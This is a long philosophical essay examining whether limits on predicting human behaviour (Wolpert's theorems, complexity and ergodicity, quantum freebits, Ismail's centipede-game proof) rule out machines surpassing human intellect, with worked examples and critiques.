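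A defender can make a stronger argument from the same paper's point about copies. If people can build a computer, the universe can presumably contain a copy of it. The theorem then implies that at least one of the two must fail to predict the other, so nobody can build a computer that infallibly predicts every other system. If the office worker took advice from a copy of the machine, the original might be unable to guarantee a correct forecast of her even if she never looked at the original's screen.

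### Allowing for some error

Wolpert's impossibility results concern answers that are guaranteed to be correct, and they can become much weaker once occasional mistakes are allowed. He shows that two devices can each predict the other with arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy, even if any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other.

In one case of his construction, Alice and Bob are nearly always both asked whether the other will answer yes. Their answers then agree, so both are right. The other 4 per cent of the time, their questions clash: one is asked whether the other will answer yes, and the other is asked whether the first will answer no. One of them must then be wrong. If they share these mistakes equally, each is right 98 per cent of the time, and the figure rises further as clashes become rarer.

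The limit is more serious if the questions are independent. Suppose separate coin tosses decide which questions Alice and Bob get. Their questions then clash in two of the four equally likely combinations, and each clash produces at least one mistake. Across the four combinations, at least two of their eight answers are wrong, so if they share the mistakes equally, neither can be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Wolpert proves a general bound of this kind on the product of the two accuracies, and notes that it looks like Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

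But the 75 per cent limit applies only to how well Alice and Bob can answer these particular questions about each other, not to how well either can predict the weather or an office worker who is not trying to predict them. The limit premise is about people, most of whom are not trying to predict a computer's answers.

### Choosing an output instead of predicting it

A machine that advises people may not need to predict its own advice, because it can choose what to advise. Suppose it estimates that the office worker has a 90 per cent chance of going left if it recommends the left door, a 20 per cent chance if it recommends the right door and a 70 per cent chance if it recommends nothing. These forecasts are conditional on the machine's output. The machine can compare the three, pick the output with the best result and only then forecast what she will do.

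Wolpert uses this kind of planning against MacKay, who claimed that a prediction about a person's future cannot take account of the effect of his learning it. Wolpert says in his 2017 paper that this is "just not true", and that engineers' methods of adaptive control refute it, in particular Bellman's equations. (In Marshall's article the following year, he nevertheless describes his own results as extensions of MacKay's statement. The two remarks are compatible if MacKay was right about some predictions and wrong to generalise.)

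A Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, deals with choices that affect later choices. In a common form it is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Here s is the current situation, a is a possible output, r is the immediate benefit, and p is the probability that the next situation will be s′. V(s) is the expected total benefit from situation s if the machine chooses as well as possible from then on. The machine can start with the last decision and work backwards.

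For example, suppose the machine is meant to keep the office worker dry on Thursday and Friday. On Thursday it can recommend the left door, which gives her an 80 per cent chance of staying dry and preserves her trust, or the right door, which gives her a 90 per cent chance but takes her on such a long detour that she stops trusting it. On Friday its best advice will give her a 90 per cent chance of staying dry if she still trusts it, and 60 per cent if she doesn't. The left door gives an expected 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 dry evenings and the right door 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, so the machine recommends the left.

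This calculation includes a forecast of the machine's own behaviour on Friday, but this is harmless because the machine works out the best advice for each situation and assumes it will give that advice. It also does not have to consider every sequence of outputs. Twenty evenings with two possible recommendations each allow more than a million sequences, but if all that matters is whether she trusts the machine, it has to consider only two situations per evening, or forty in all.

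The method fails when the machine does not know how it will make its later decisions. A machine that kept redesigning itself, as Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to do, might make Friday's decisions with a procedure it had not yet invented on Thursday. Popper's argument about discoveries applies here, so the machine could not calculate all its later advice in advance. It could still make conditional forecasts for its next output, and it could fix some of Friday's advice on Thursday and store it. Conditional forecasts let a machine act sensibly among people who listen to it, but they do not let it predict everything those people will ever do.

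### Predicting an act while deciding on it

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can predict her own choice while she is still making up her mind. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that she cannot even assign probabilities to her options. One of their arguments assumes that the bets a person would accept reveal her probabilities. Suppose a colleague offers the office worker a ticket that pays £10 if she goes left. Buying it would give her a £10 reason to go left, so the price she would pay depends on how much she minds going left and reveals little about how likely she had thought it was. They also argued that such a probability would be useless to her, because she needs to know how good each option is, not how likely she is to take it.

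Wlodek Rabinowicz criticised both arguments in "Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?" (2002), and Alan Hájek defended self-prediction in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016). The betting argument seems to show only that bets are a bad way to measure these probabilities. A thermometer hot enough to warm the water gives a bad reading, but the water still had a temperature beforehand. A belief can also exist without being useful for the decision at hand. The office worker may be fairly sure that she will go left, as she does on most evenings, while she is still checking how hard it is raining.

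Even if Spohn and Levi are right, the gap in the machine's knowledge lasts only until it decides. Syrakos allows that an agent with free will can predict its own acts in a weak sense, because it knows what it has decided, although it might still change its mind. If the machine cannot assign a probability to its advice at 5.59 but settles on it at six, it can then forecast the office worker's reaction as well as before. The gap is a problem only if the machine must have a complete forecast at every moment, even while it is still choosing.

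### The same limits for people

Wolpert's theorems apply to people as much as to machines. In his earlier paper, he says that the "computer" can include one or more people, and that human intelligence is therefore guaranteed to be wrong sometimes. His definition does not depend on how a device reaches its answers, so even a mind with powers beyond those of any computer would be unable to infer its own answer. He contrasts this with an argument by Seth Lloyd, who used the halting problem to show that people cannot predict their own future conclusions. Unlike Wolpert, Lloyd had to assume that people can carry out any computation.

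People could not fully predict themselves either, even if their minds were non-physical. Syrakos, who believes they are, points out that free will would itself prevent a person from predicting her own choices exactly. If she is instead a purely physical system, he thinks her brain cannot fully predict itself for the same reasons a computer cannot.

The theorems therefore cannot by themselves show that humans are superior to machines. A defender of the argument from prediction can reply that they were never meant to, since the limit premise is only that no computer can predict everyone, which can be true even if no human can either. But the argument then depends entirely on the requirement premise, that a machine would have to predict everyone to surpass us, and Wolpert's results suggest that infallibility is a strange thing to require. They rule out infallible memory as well as infallible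 prediction, yet an ordinary phone can store far more telephone numbers than its owner can remember.

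## Whether human beings are too complex to model

The limits on self-prediction would apply even if the people around the machine were simple. Another defence of the limit premise is that a human being may be so complex that nobody can produce a mathematical model of her that is good enough for a computer to run. Jobst Landgrebe, founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith develop this idea in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025) and in several shorter pieces.

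Landgrebe and Smith argue that the only way to engineer a machine as intelligent as a human is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system. Programmers would need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour, and they say nobody can make such a model of a complex system like this one. They conclude that nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence, or even one as generally able as a crow. They also conclude that a singularity is impossible, because a machine that set out to design its own successor would at first have to persuade people to help, which would require human-level intelligence.

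According to the argument from prediction, a machine that had already surpassed us could predict us. Landgrebe and Smith instead think that engineers would have to predict a brain's behaviour before they could build such a machine. A reader can therefore accept their claims about modelling people, which would support the limit premise, and still reject their claims about building machines.

### What makes a system complex

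Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that everything in a human being obeys physical laws, but that nobody can use those laws to calculate what a person will do. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A mechanical clock can have hundreds of parts and still be a logic system. In a complex system, the parts depend on one another and evolve, energy keeps flowing through it, behaviour varies with context, and the set of possible states is unstable.

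A model of the office worker's journey home could start with the two doors. But the worker might later take up cycling, move across the river or start working from home, and each change would alter what the model has to cover. No list made today would include every option she will ever have.

Conversation is one of Landgrebe and Smith's main examples. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argue that for mathematical reasons nobody can program a machine to master human dialogue in full generality, though machines can do well in narrow contexts. They think that new contexts keep arising in a dialogue and that the speakers' intentions keep shifting.

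In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) accept that computers can partially model complex systems, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. But a partial model might be enough for good probabilistic forecasts of most people, just as weather forecasters can give useful odds of rain. Landgrebe and Smith's argument therefore supports the limit premise mainly when "predict" means "predict almost exactly".

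### Averages that mislead

In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith use the concept of ergodicity to explain why past data can be a bad guide to the future. A process is ergodic if the average for one case over a long time equals the average over all possible cases. If X(t) is the quantity of interest at time t, and E[X] is its average over all cases, this means that

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

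Suppose a hundred people work in an office, and each of them independently has a 70 per cent chance of leaving by the left door every evening. On a typical evening about 70 of them go left, and over the years each of them goes left on about 70 per cent of evenings. The average across people matches the average for each person over time, so the process is ergodic. Now suppose that 70 of them always go left and 30 always go right. An observer still counts 70 on the left every evening, but nobody goes left 70 per cent of the time. This process is not ergodic, because nobody ever switches doors.

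Landgrebe and Smith take a financial example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler tosses a fair coin repeatedly. Each head multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and each tail multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But a single gambler who plays for a long time gets about as many tails as heads. One of each multiplies her wealth by 0.9, so she typically loses about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). If everyone starts with £100, the average after a hundred rounds is about £13,150, because a few extremely lucky gamblers hold almost all the money, while a gambler with fifty heads and fifty tails has about 52 pence.

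So an average over many people can be badly wrong about one of them. But the gamble is still easy to model, since a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. The office where each person has a fixed door is not ergodic either, and its staff are easier to predict than people who choose at random. After watching for one evening, a forecaster would correctly predict everyone's door from then on.

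Landgrebe and Smith partly concede this. They say the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its recurrent patterns. Their case then depends on people lacking such patterns, which a theorem about averages cannot establish. The office worker's preference for the left door is such a pattern, even if it will not last forever.

### From past data to future behaviour

The essay's next step concerns machine learning. A program learns from examples by adjusting itself until its average error on them is small. Suppose xᵢ is a past situation, yᵢ is what happened, f(xᵢ) is the program's forecast, and ℓ measures how wrong the forecast was. The average error on n past cases is

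R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The programmer cares about the expected error on new cases. In learning theory, programmers estimate this from the error on past cases, assuming that past and future cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails for people, because human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic. For example, a program that had learned the office worker's habits from a year of evenings might predict them badly once a railway station opened beside the right-hand door.

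The danger is real, partly because people react to a model's forecasts, but it doesn't follow from non-ergodicity. The gambler's wealth is non-ergodic, yet the coin and the two multipliers never change, so a program could learn them from early rounds and use them in every later one.

When the distribution changes, the theory no longer guarantees that the program will do well, but the program may do well anyway. Perhaps it has learned something that still holds, such as that she takes the shortest way to her train. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim that no program could ever cope with the changes that people cope with.

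They say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. If so, at least one physical system, the brain, copes without an adequate mathematical model of its surroundings. The office worker adapts to the new station without solving any equations about the city. If her brain does this by ordinary physical processes, a computer that reproduced those processes ought to be able to do it too.

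### Simulating a brain

Physicalists often put this objection in terms of the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. It holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary one cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems by his standard. A brain is a finite physical system, so a suitable computer could simulate it, and the simulation would presumably be as intelligent as the brain.

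Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation needs equations and a starting state which nobody can obtain. For an isolated quantum system, the operator that turns the state now into the state after time t is

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the energies and interactions of all the parts. For a brain, H would have to cover roughly 10²⁶ particles. A brain is not isolated either, so researchers would also have to describe the surroundings with which it constantly exchanges energy and information.

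This argument is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to forecast a particular person by copying her particle by particle, but it is a weaker defence of mathematical impossibility. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith distinguish what present technology cannot do, what the laws of physics forbid and what mathematics rules out. They say they mainly mean mathematical impossibility, and that shortcomings in data or hardware are not the reason. In the essay, however, they accept that a brain might be simulable in principle and argue that nobody can obtain the model in practice because nobody can measure 10²⁶ particles, which is a shortcoming in the data.

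They also point out that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events and would not predict an open environment. Suppose engineers copied the office worker's brain into a computer. The copy and the original would soon have different experiences, and after a month the copy might be a poor guide to which door she will take, though it would still be as intelligent as she is. So this point supports the limit premise, which is about predicting people, but not the claim that no machine can match a person's intellect.

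Other opponents appeal to a theorem about neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a network with a single layer of units between its input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, from what a person perceives to what she does, some network would come very close to it. Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that the theorem does not provide a way to find that network by training, and that it assumes a fixed function over a fixed range. The theorem therefore does not prove that machine intelligence is possible, though their answer does not show that training will fail.

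### What a proof of impossibility would need

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, thinks Landgrebe and Smith have shown only a limit of current methods. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) finds evidence in their book that there is no known mathematical method for modelling complex systems, but none that there could never be one.

A proof of the stronger claim might resemble Turing's proof about the halting problem, which derives a contradiction from assuming that a program can solve it. Landgrebe and Smith cite the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but they don't derive a contradiction from assuming that someone has modelled a brain. They say that modelling one would take discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an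 advance would never come. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, and that two great physicists can be wrong.

Landgrebe and Smith also compare an artificial general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is not very apt, because a perpetual motion machine would break known laws of physics, but they name no law that an intelligent computer would break.

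Rapaport also points out that part of their case is nearly true by definition. They describe complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough to make predictions reliable enough for technology. It follows trivially that nobody can model a complex system that well, so the hard question is whether human thinking is one. A textbook they rely on, by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, describes complex systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible.

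### Whether an imperfect model would do

Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith demand much more than intelligence requires. In his terms, one system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. Two programs that alphabetize a list of names by different methods simulate each other without emulating each other. He thinks a machine would only have to simulate human thinking, and only roughly. People differ in how well they think, so a machine would have human-level intelligence if it fell anywhere within their range.

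Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it, and that a better test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents. He adds that a complete model could even be a hindrance, borrowing an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek. A description of every atom of gas in a hot-air balloon would only distract the person flying it. People, too, act on a very incomplete picture of the world.

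Landgrebe and Smith could answer that they accept partial models and doubt only that these amount to general intelligence. They argue in the essay that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to function, since drugs or disease that disturb only part of the brain can do serious harm. This is good evidence about brains but poor evidence about machines of a different design, just as a petrol car's need for pistons doesn't show that an electric car needs them.

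Rapaport defends the possibility of machines about as able as people, but says he is not arguing for the singularity. He accepts that a singularity would be unattainable if it required a perfect model, though he doubts it would. His criticism therefore removes an objection to human-level machines without showing that any machine will surpass humans.

### Intelligence without a copy of the brain

If engineers could reach human-level intelligence without emulating a brain, the difficulty of modelling brains would not stop them. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Landgrebe and Smith reject such strategies, partly on the grounds that a computer can only run mathematical models. Every program is mathematical, but it does not have to be a mathematical description of a brain. A pocket calculator, for example, divides numbers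 without containing a model of a child doing long division.

The book discusses a more impressive case, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. DeepMind had programs play against each other to develop new strategies, and AlphaGo outplayed humans. Landgrebe and Smith call this a stunning achievement but think the method works only for a narrow set of problems, because Go has fixed rules and a well-defined set of positions, unlike the world outside the board. AlphaGo shows that a machine can beat people at a task without emulating their brains, but not that a machine could be generally intelligent without doing so.

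Natural selection, though, produced general intelligence without a model of a brain. Engineers can likewise train a neural network without knowing in advance how it will solve problems. They choose a measure of success and a procedure for adjusting the network. Landgrebe and Smith reply that training still depends on data, and that there is no representative sample of human life. The disagreement is then about how well trained programs handle situations their data did not cover, which experiments can help settle.

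### The dispute over benchmarks

Benchmarks are standard sets of test problems, and developers often cite rising scores on them as evidence of general ability. Landgrebe and Smith think these scores are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems taken from real programming projects. A model must repair the code, and its repair counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. The best systems scored nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of these problems that human reviewers had checked.

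In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and judged 59.4 per cent of them materially flawed, some because their tests rejected correct fixes. The staff also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions without working them out, probably because the solutions were in their training data.

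Remembering a solution makes a model seem more capable than it is, while a test that rejects correct repairs makes it seem less capable. Both faults are reasons to distrust the benchmark, but only the first supports Landgrebe and Smith's view that it overstates what machines can do.

They then turn to SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark designed to limit such contamination. They report that leading models scored about 23 per cent on it at release, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. They grant that the new tasks are also longer and harder, which explains some of the gap.

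The 23 per cent score at release measured only the models of that time, so it cannot establish a lasting limit. Higher scores on a public benchmark would not be clean evidence of general ability either, because its tasks can end up in training data. If flawed tests rejected every correct repair for a fifth of a benchmark's tasks, a model that solved every problem honestly would score only 80 per cent, so a score of 90 would be suspicious.

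Landgrebe and Smith conclude that faulty benchmarks weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but do not show that it is impossible. They acknowledge that models still achieve measurable, though lower, scores on tests that resist contamination. But they predict that machines will be unable to cope if testers keep supplying new material that no model has trained on. Good results on such tests would count against that prediction. The results of these tests would have little bearing on the limit premise, since repairing software does not involve forecasting what any particular person will do.

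### Quantum facts that nobody can copy

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Scott Aaronson asks whether physics might stop even the most advanced machine from learning enough about a particular person's brain to predict what they will do, unless it destroys the brain in the process.

Aaronson does not think ordinary quantum randomness would be enough. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the probability precisely. If the office worker's choice depended on an event like that, with a 70 per cent chance of sending her left, a machine could know that probability and give a perfect probabilistic forecast. Aaronson is interested in what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, where there is no agreed way to assign a probability. His example is whether humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within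 500 years.

Quantum mechanics could protect this kind of uncertainty through the no-cloning theorem. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, has a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, in which the numbers α and β determine the chances that a measurement will give 0 or 1. A measurement gives only one of those two results, and the other information about α and β is lost. Nobody can get round this by copying the qubit first. Suppose a device turned |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Because quantum mechanics is linear, the device would turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

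α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

Two true copies would instead have the state

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

These differ unless α or β is zero, so no device can copy every unknown qubit.

Aaronson then supposes that some qubits have survived from the beginning of the universe, and that nothing large enough to be measured without disturbing it would have revealed their states. He calls them freebits. If one of them affected a photon that reached the office worker's brain, the photon might shift a few molecules near a channel in a nerve cell and cause that cell, and then others, to fire. The machine could then be unable to give even the right probability that she will go left. Sealing the forecast would not help, because the machine would lack the facts needed to make it.

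If Aaronson's picture were right, it would give the limit premise unusually strong support, because it applies even to forecasts that are both probabilistic and sealed. But he says he remains sceptical of it, and claims only that it is coherent and that evidence could refute it. Nobody knows whether freebits exist. One possible carrier is the faint radiation left over from the early universe, but it dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so conditions at that time might explain its state. A person deep in a mine would also be shielded from it, and it would be odd if going underground made her predictable. Even if freebits exist and affect brains, they might influence only some decisions, in which case a machine could still forecast the office worker well on most evenings.

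Freebits would not prevent anyone from building an intelligent machine. Aaronson distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating "some brain-like entity" that could pass for human in conversation, and only the first requires facts about an actual person's brain.

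## A game-theoretic proof against superhuman machines

Game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do, provides a defence of the argument from prediction without a theory of the brain. The defence is based on what a machine would have to know about a person to beat her.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. Suppose the machine wins a penny from the office worker if the coins match, and she wins one from it if they differ. The machine then wins exactly when it has guessed her choice.

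If she tosses a fair coin and the machine shows heads with probability q, her expected payoff in pennies is

½ [q(−1) + (1 − q)(+1)] + ½ [q(+1) + (1 − q)(−1)] = 0.

The first bracket is for tosses that land heads and the second for tosses that land tails. The answer is zero for every q, so the machine's intelligence in choosing q makes no difference as long as it cannot see the coin. The coin gives her no advantage either, since she would also only break even on average against a toddler. If she chooses for herself and shows heads 70 per cent of the time, a machine that knows this can show heads every round and win an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 pennies per round.

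So a machine can surpass a person in this game only by predicting her better than chance. This is the requirement premise restricted to a single game.

### Ismail's four assumptions

In *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Ismail, an economist at King's College London, tried to prove something similar about machines in general. Ismail considers a person H and a machine M who play games in which they take turns and see every earlier move. This excludes matching pennies, where the players move at the same time. H and M play each game in both roles equally often, as chess players alternate colours.

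In the revised text of November 2023, one player outperforms the other if, given the other's strategy, she has some strategy that earns her a strictly higher expected payoff than the other gets, however often they repeat the contest. Ismail's four assumptions are:

1. Strategic unpredictability: whatever strategy M predicts for H, she is free to choose a different one, in any game where she has at least two.
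2. Access to the machine's strategy: at every point in every game, H can take M's strategy as given, much as if she had a chess engine beside her.
3. Rationality: whatever M's strategy is, H chooses a strategy that maximises her own expected payoff against it.
4. Superhuman machine: M outperforms H in at least one game, H outperforms M in none, and in every game there is some human strategy against which M earns at least what people earn on average.

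The last clause is there because in many games both players can gain by cooperating. Without it, a machine that ruined both itself and its opponent might count as superhuman.

Ismail's theorem is that the four assumptions cannot all be true. If so, a machine that was superhuman against rational people who knew its strategy would have to be able to predict them. This is the requirement premise with two conditions added. Strategic unpredictability serves as the limit premise, but Ismail assumes it without proof. He says only that if the brain works by quantum mechanics, the no-cloning theorem would make the assumption harder to violate.

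The original version, *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022), differed from the revision in several ways. It called the unpredictability assumption "Freedom of the Mind" and used it to forbid M from digitally cloning H's brain. H could read and copy M's source code but not change it. Human experts decided whether M's play was good enough, rather than average payoffs. Outperforming meant earning more with the strategies the players actually used, whereas in the revision it is enough that a strategy for earning more exists.

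### The proof

Ismail's proof uses the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal devised. Two players take turns to stop the game or continue, and the total payoff grows as they continue. With six decisions and Ismail's payoffs, the game looks like this:

| Decision | Who decides | First player gets if the game stops here | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | 2 | 1 |
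| 2 | Second player | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | First player | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Second player | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | First player | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | Second player | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | | 8 | 7 |

At decision 6 the second player prefers 8 to 7, so she stops. The first player foresees this and stops at decision 5, to get 6 instead of 5. The same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, so if both players always make their best reply, the first player stops at once and they get 2 and 1. In experiments people mostly continue at first, and so earn more.

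Suppose M is superhuman. It cannot stop at once more than three quarters of the time, because it would then earn less than people do on average. In a game with m decisions, M gets 2 when it stops at once and at most m + 2 otherwise. If it stopped at once more than three quarters of the time, its average would be below 0.75 × 2 + 0.25(m + 2), or 2 + 0.25m. Ismail calculates that people average more than 0.8m − 0.5, which is higher than 2 + 0.25m in any game with at least five decisions.

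So M must continue at the start at least a quarter of the time. H knows M's strategy and plays her best reply to it. M cannot also be playing its best reply to her, since the game would then end at once. Ismail argues that the player who makes the best reply earns more than the other, because whoever stops the game gets the larger share at that point. H therefore outperforms M, which contradicts the assumption that M is superhuman.

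The figure of 0.8m − 0.5 seems to be a mistake. Ismail takes it from a review of experiments in which games lasted, on average, at least 40 per cent of their possible length. In the table, stopping at decision t gives the two players an average of t + 0.5, so the minimum should be 0.4m + 0.5. The error matters little because the step still works in games with more than ten decisions.

Ismail also claims that any three of the assumptions are consistent. If H has no access to M's strategy, she has to act on a belief about it that may be wrong. If she is not rational, she may choose badly even when she knows M's strategy. If she is predictable, M may be able to work out exactly what she will do and exploit it. And if M need not be superhuman, nothing restricts how it plays, so no contradiction arises.

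### Whether the best reply wins

It is a mistake to infer that a player who makes the best reply will earn more than the other player. Suppose that M, moving second in the six-decision game, continues at decision 2, stops at decision 4 with probability 0.6, and always stops at decision 6. The office worker knows these probabilities but not what M will choose at decision 4. She could stop at decision 3 and get 4. If she continues and plans to stop at decision 5, she expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2, which is the most she can expect from any plan. M expects more, 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6.

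Suppose M moves first, continues at decisions 1 and 3, and stops at decision 5 with probability 0.6. Her best reply is to wait until decision 6, which gives her an expected 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2, while M again expects 5.6. Over the two games, she expects 10.4 and M expects 11.2. She knew M's strategy, chose the best reply and was free to do something else, but she still earned less than M. M's average of 5.6 is also above Ismail's minimum for the human average, which is 4.3 in this game. Her knowledge of M's odds helped M, because those odds made continuing worth the risk for her.

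So the proof fails if outperforming means actually earning more, as it did in the original version. The conclusion holds under the revised definition, because H only needs to have a strategy that would earn her more than M. In the centipede game she always has one, which is to stop at her first chance. She then gets 2 to M's 1 when she moves first, and 4 to M's 1 when she moves second and M has continued. Across both roles, she earns more than any machine that ever continues at the start.

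But she can do this without being rational or knowing anything about M's strategy. The fourth assumption then contradicts itself, because it requires both that M sometimes continue and that nobody could get ahead of M by stopping. Dropping the access or rationality assumption would not remove the contradiction, so Ismail's claim that any three assumptions are consistent would be false. Getting ahead by stopping is also an odd kind of superiority, because against the M described above, stopping at once would earn her 6 over the two games instead of 10.4, and she would outperform M only because M would get 2.

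Another game might still provide a valid proof. Ismail expects the argument could extend to other games in which cooperation is crucial, but does not work through an example. The paper was published in a journal as *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (Ismail, 2024). In March 2025, EconPapers, a database of economics research, listed no citations of it.

### From the theorem to superior intellect

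Even if the proof is correct, losing a game doesn't show that a machine has an inferior intellect. Ismail's definition lets a superhuman machine tie with people in some games, which allows for games like noughts and crosses, where any careful child can force a draw. But it disqualifies a machine that a person can outperform in even one game. Ismail has a good reason to look beyond games with a winner and a loser, because, as he says in King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024), most economic and social interactions are not like that. But a machine that did better than everyone at science, business and diplomacy would surely surpass us in intellect, even if it sometimes earned less than its partner in the centipede game.

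The access assumption also gives H a large advantage, because she knows M's strategy while M may not have access to hers. She may therefore outperform M without being more intelligent.

People would not get this access automatically, either. Ismail recommends giving selected researchers access to work on superhuman machines, and controlling access to certain human data so that people stay unpredictable. Neither policy would be necessary if his assumptions were bound to hold. Access would also be of little use to someone who could not understand what she saw. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even if they know its final goals. The office worker could run a copy of M to find out what it would do, but she would then be relying on M's intellect to beat it.

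Rationality can also make H predictable. If H has only one best reply to M's strategy, a rational H will choose it, and M can work out that reply from its own strategy. She can still do something else, like the contrarian at the two doors, but she will earn less. In the centipede example, M can predict that she will wait until decision 5 or 6, and it profits when she does.

### People as sources of randomness

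Matching pennies is a convenient way to test people's ability to be unpredictable at will. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon at Bell Laboratories each built a machine from electrical relays to play the game against their colleagues. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains how the machines worked and recreates them in software.

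Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won the last play, whether it had won the play before that, and whether it had repeated its choice in between. For each situation it kept a running count, from −3 to +3, of whether repeating or switching would have won. If it had won the last two times it was in a situation, it followed the count. If it had won one of the two, it followed the count with three-to-one odds. If it had lost both, it played at random.

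Shannon's machine used about half as many relays. It sorted the opponent's behaviour into the same kind of situations, and if she had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, it bet that she would do it again. Otherwise it played at random. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes Shannon's 1953 memo, in which he remarked that the machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's method than to John von Neumann's. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a boy wins at a similar game by working out how his opponents think, whereas von Neumann's method is to choose at random with equal odds.

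The two engineers also connected their machines through a third that acted as umpire. Shannon's won by about 55 to 45 over several thousand plays. Breazu and colleagues got an average score of 55.8 to 44.2 in games of 100 plays between their software versions of the two machines. They then wrote a program that looks for longer patterns, and it beat Shannon's machine by 57.3 to 42.7. This program usually beat people too, but they published no scores for those games because the results varied so much from person to person.

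According to Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), the writer William Poundstone knows of only one person who could beat Shannon's machine: Shannon himself. Shannon had designed it, so his success fits Ismail's idea that knowing a machine's strategy helps. But the machine was simple enough for a person to follow in his head.

Such simple machines can win because people find it extremely hard to produce random sequences. Satat makes this point in *Mind Reader*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and notes that two truly random players would have equal chances. A fair coin repeats its last result half the time, but people who try to imitate one usually switch too often. If the office worker switches on 60 per cent of rounds, a machine that always bets on a switch wins an average of 0.2 pennies a round. A more recent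 program, described in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (2019), keeps revising a model of how its opponent makes decisions.

People are bad at acting randomly, which weakens the argument from strategic unpredictability but does not refute it, because a person can toss a coin instead. In matching pennies she loses nothing by doing so. In most games, and most of life, some options are better than others, so she has to give up some of the benefit to be unpredictable. If the office worker in the centipede example tossed a coin at each decision, her expected total over the two games would be 8 instead of 10.4. The machine could not predict when she would stop, though it could calculate the exact odds.

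## Whether surpassing people requires predicting them

The argument from prediction fails if a machine could surpass everyone without being able to predict everyone. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine allows this. The requirement premise therefore needs a closer connection between intellect and prediction, which some well-known theories of intelligence seem to provide.

### Intelligence as prediction

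In *On Intelligence* (2004), the computer engineer Jeff Hawkins argued that prediction is the main job of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In one of his examples, someone secretly moves the knob on a front door by a couple of inches. The owner notices as soon as she reaches for it, because her brain had predicted where her hand would meet the knob. If intelligence consists of predictions like this, being more intelligent means predicting more things correctly.

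In "The Social Function of Intellect" (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey observed that apes seem cleverer than they need to be to find food, and suggested that they need the extra intelligence to anticipate and outmanoeuvre one another. If human intellect evolved for that purpose, a machine with much more of it should be very good at predicting people.

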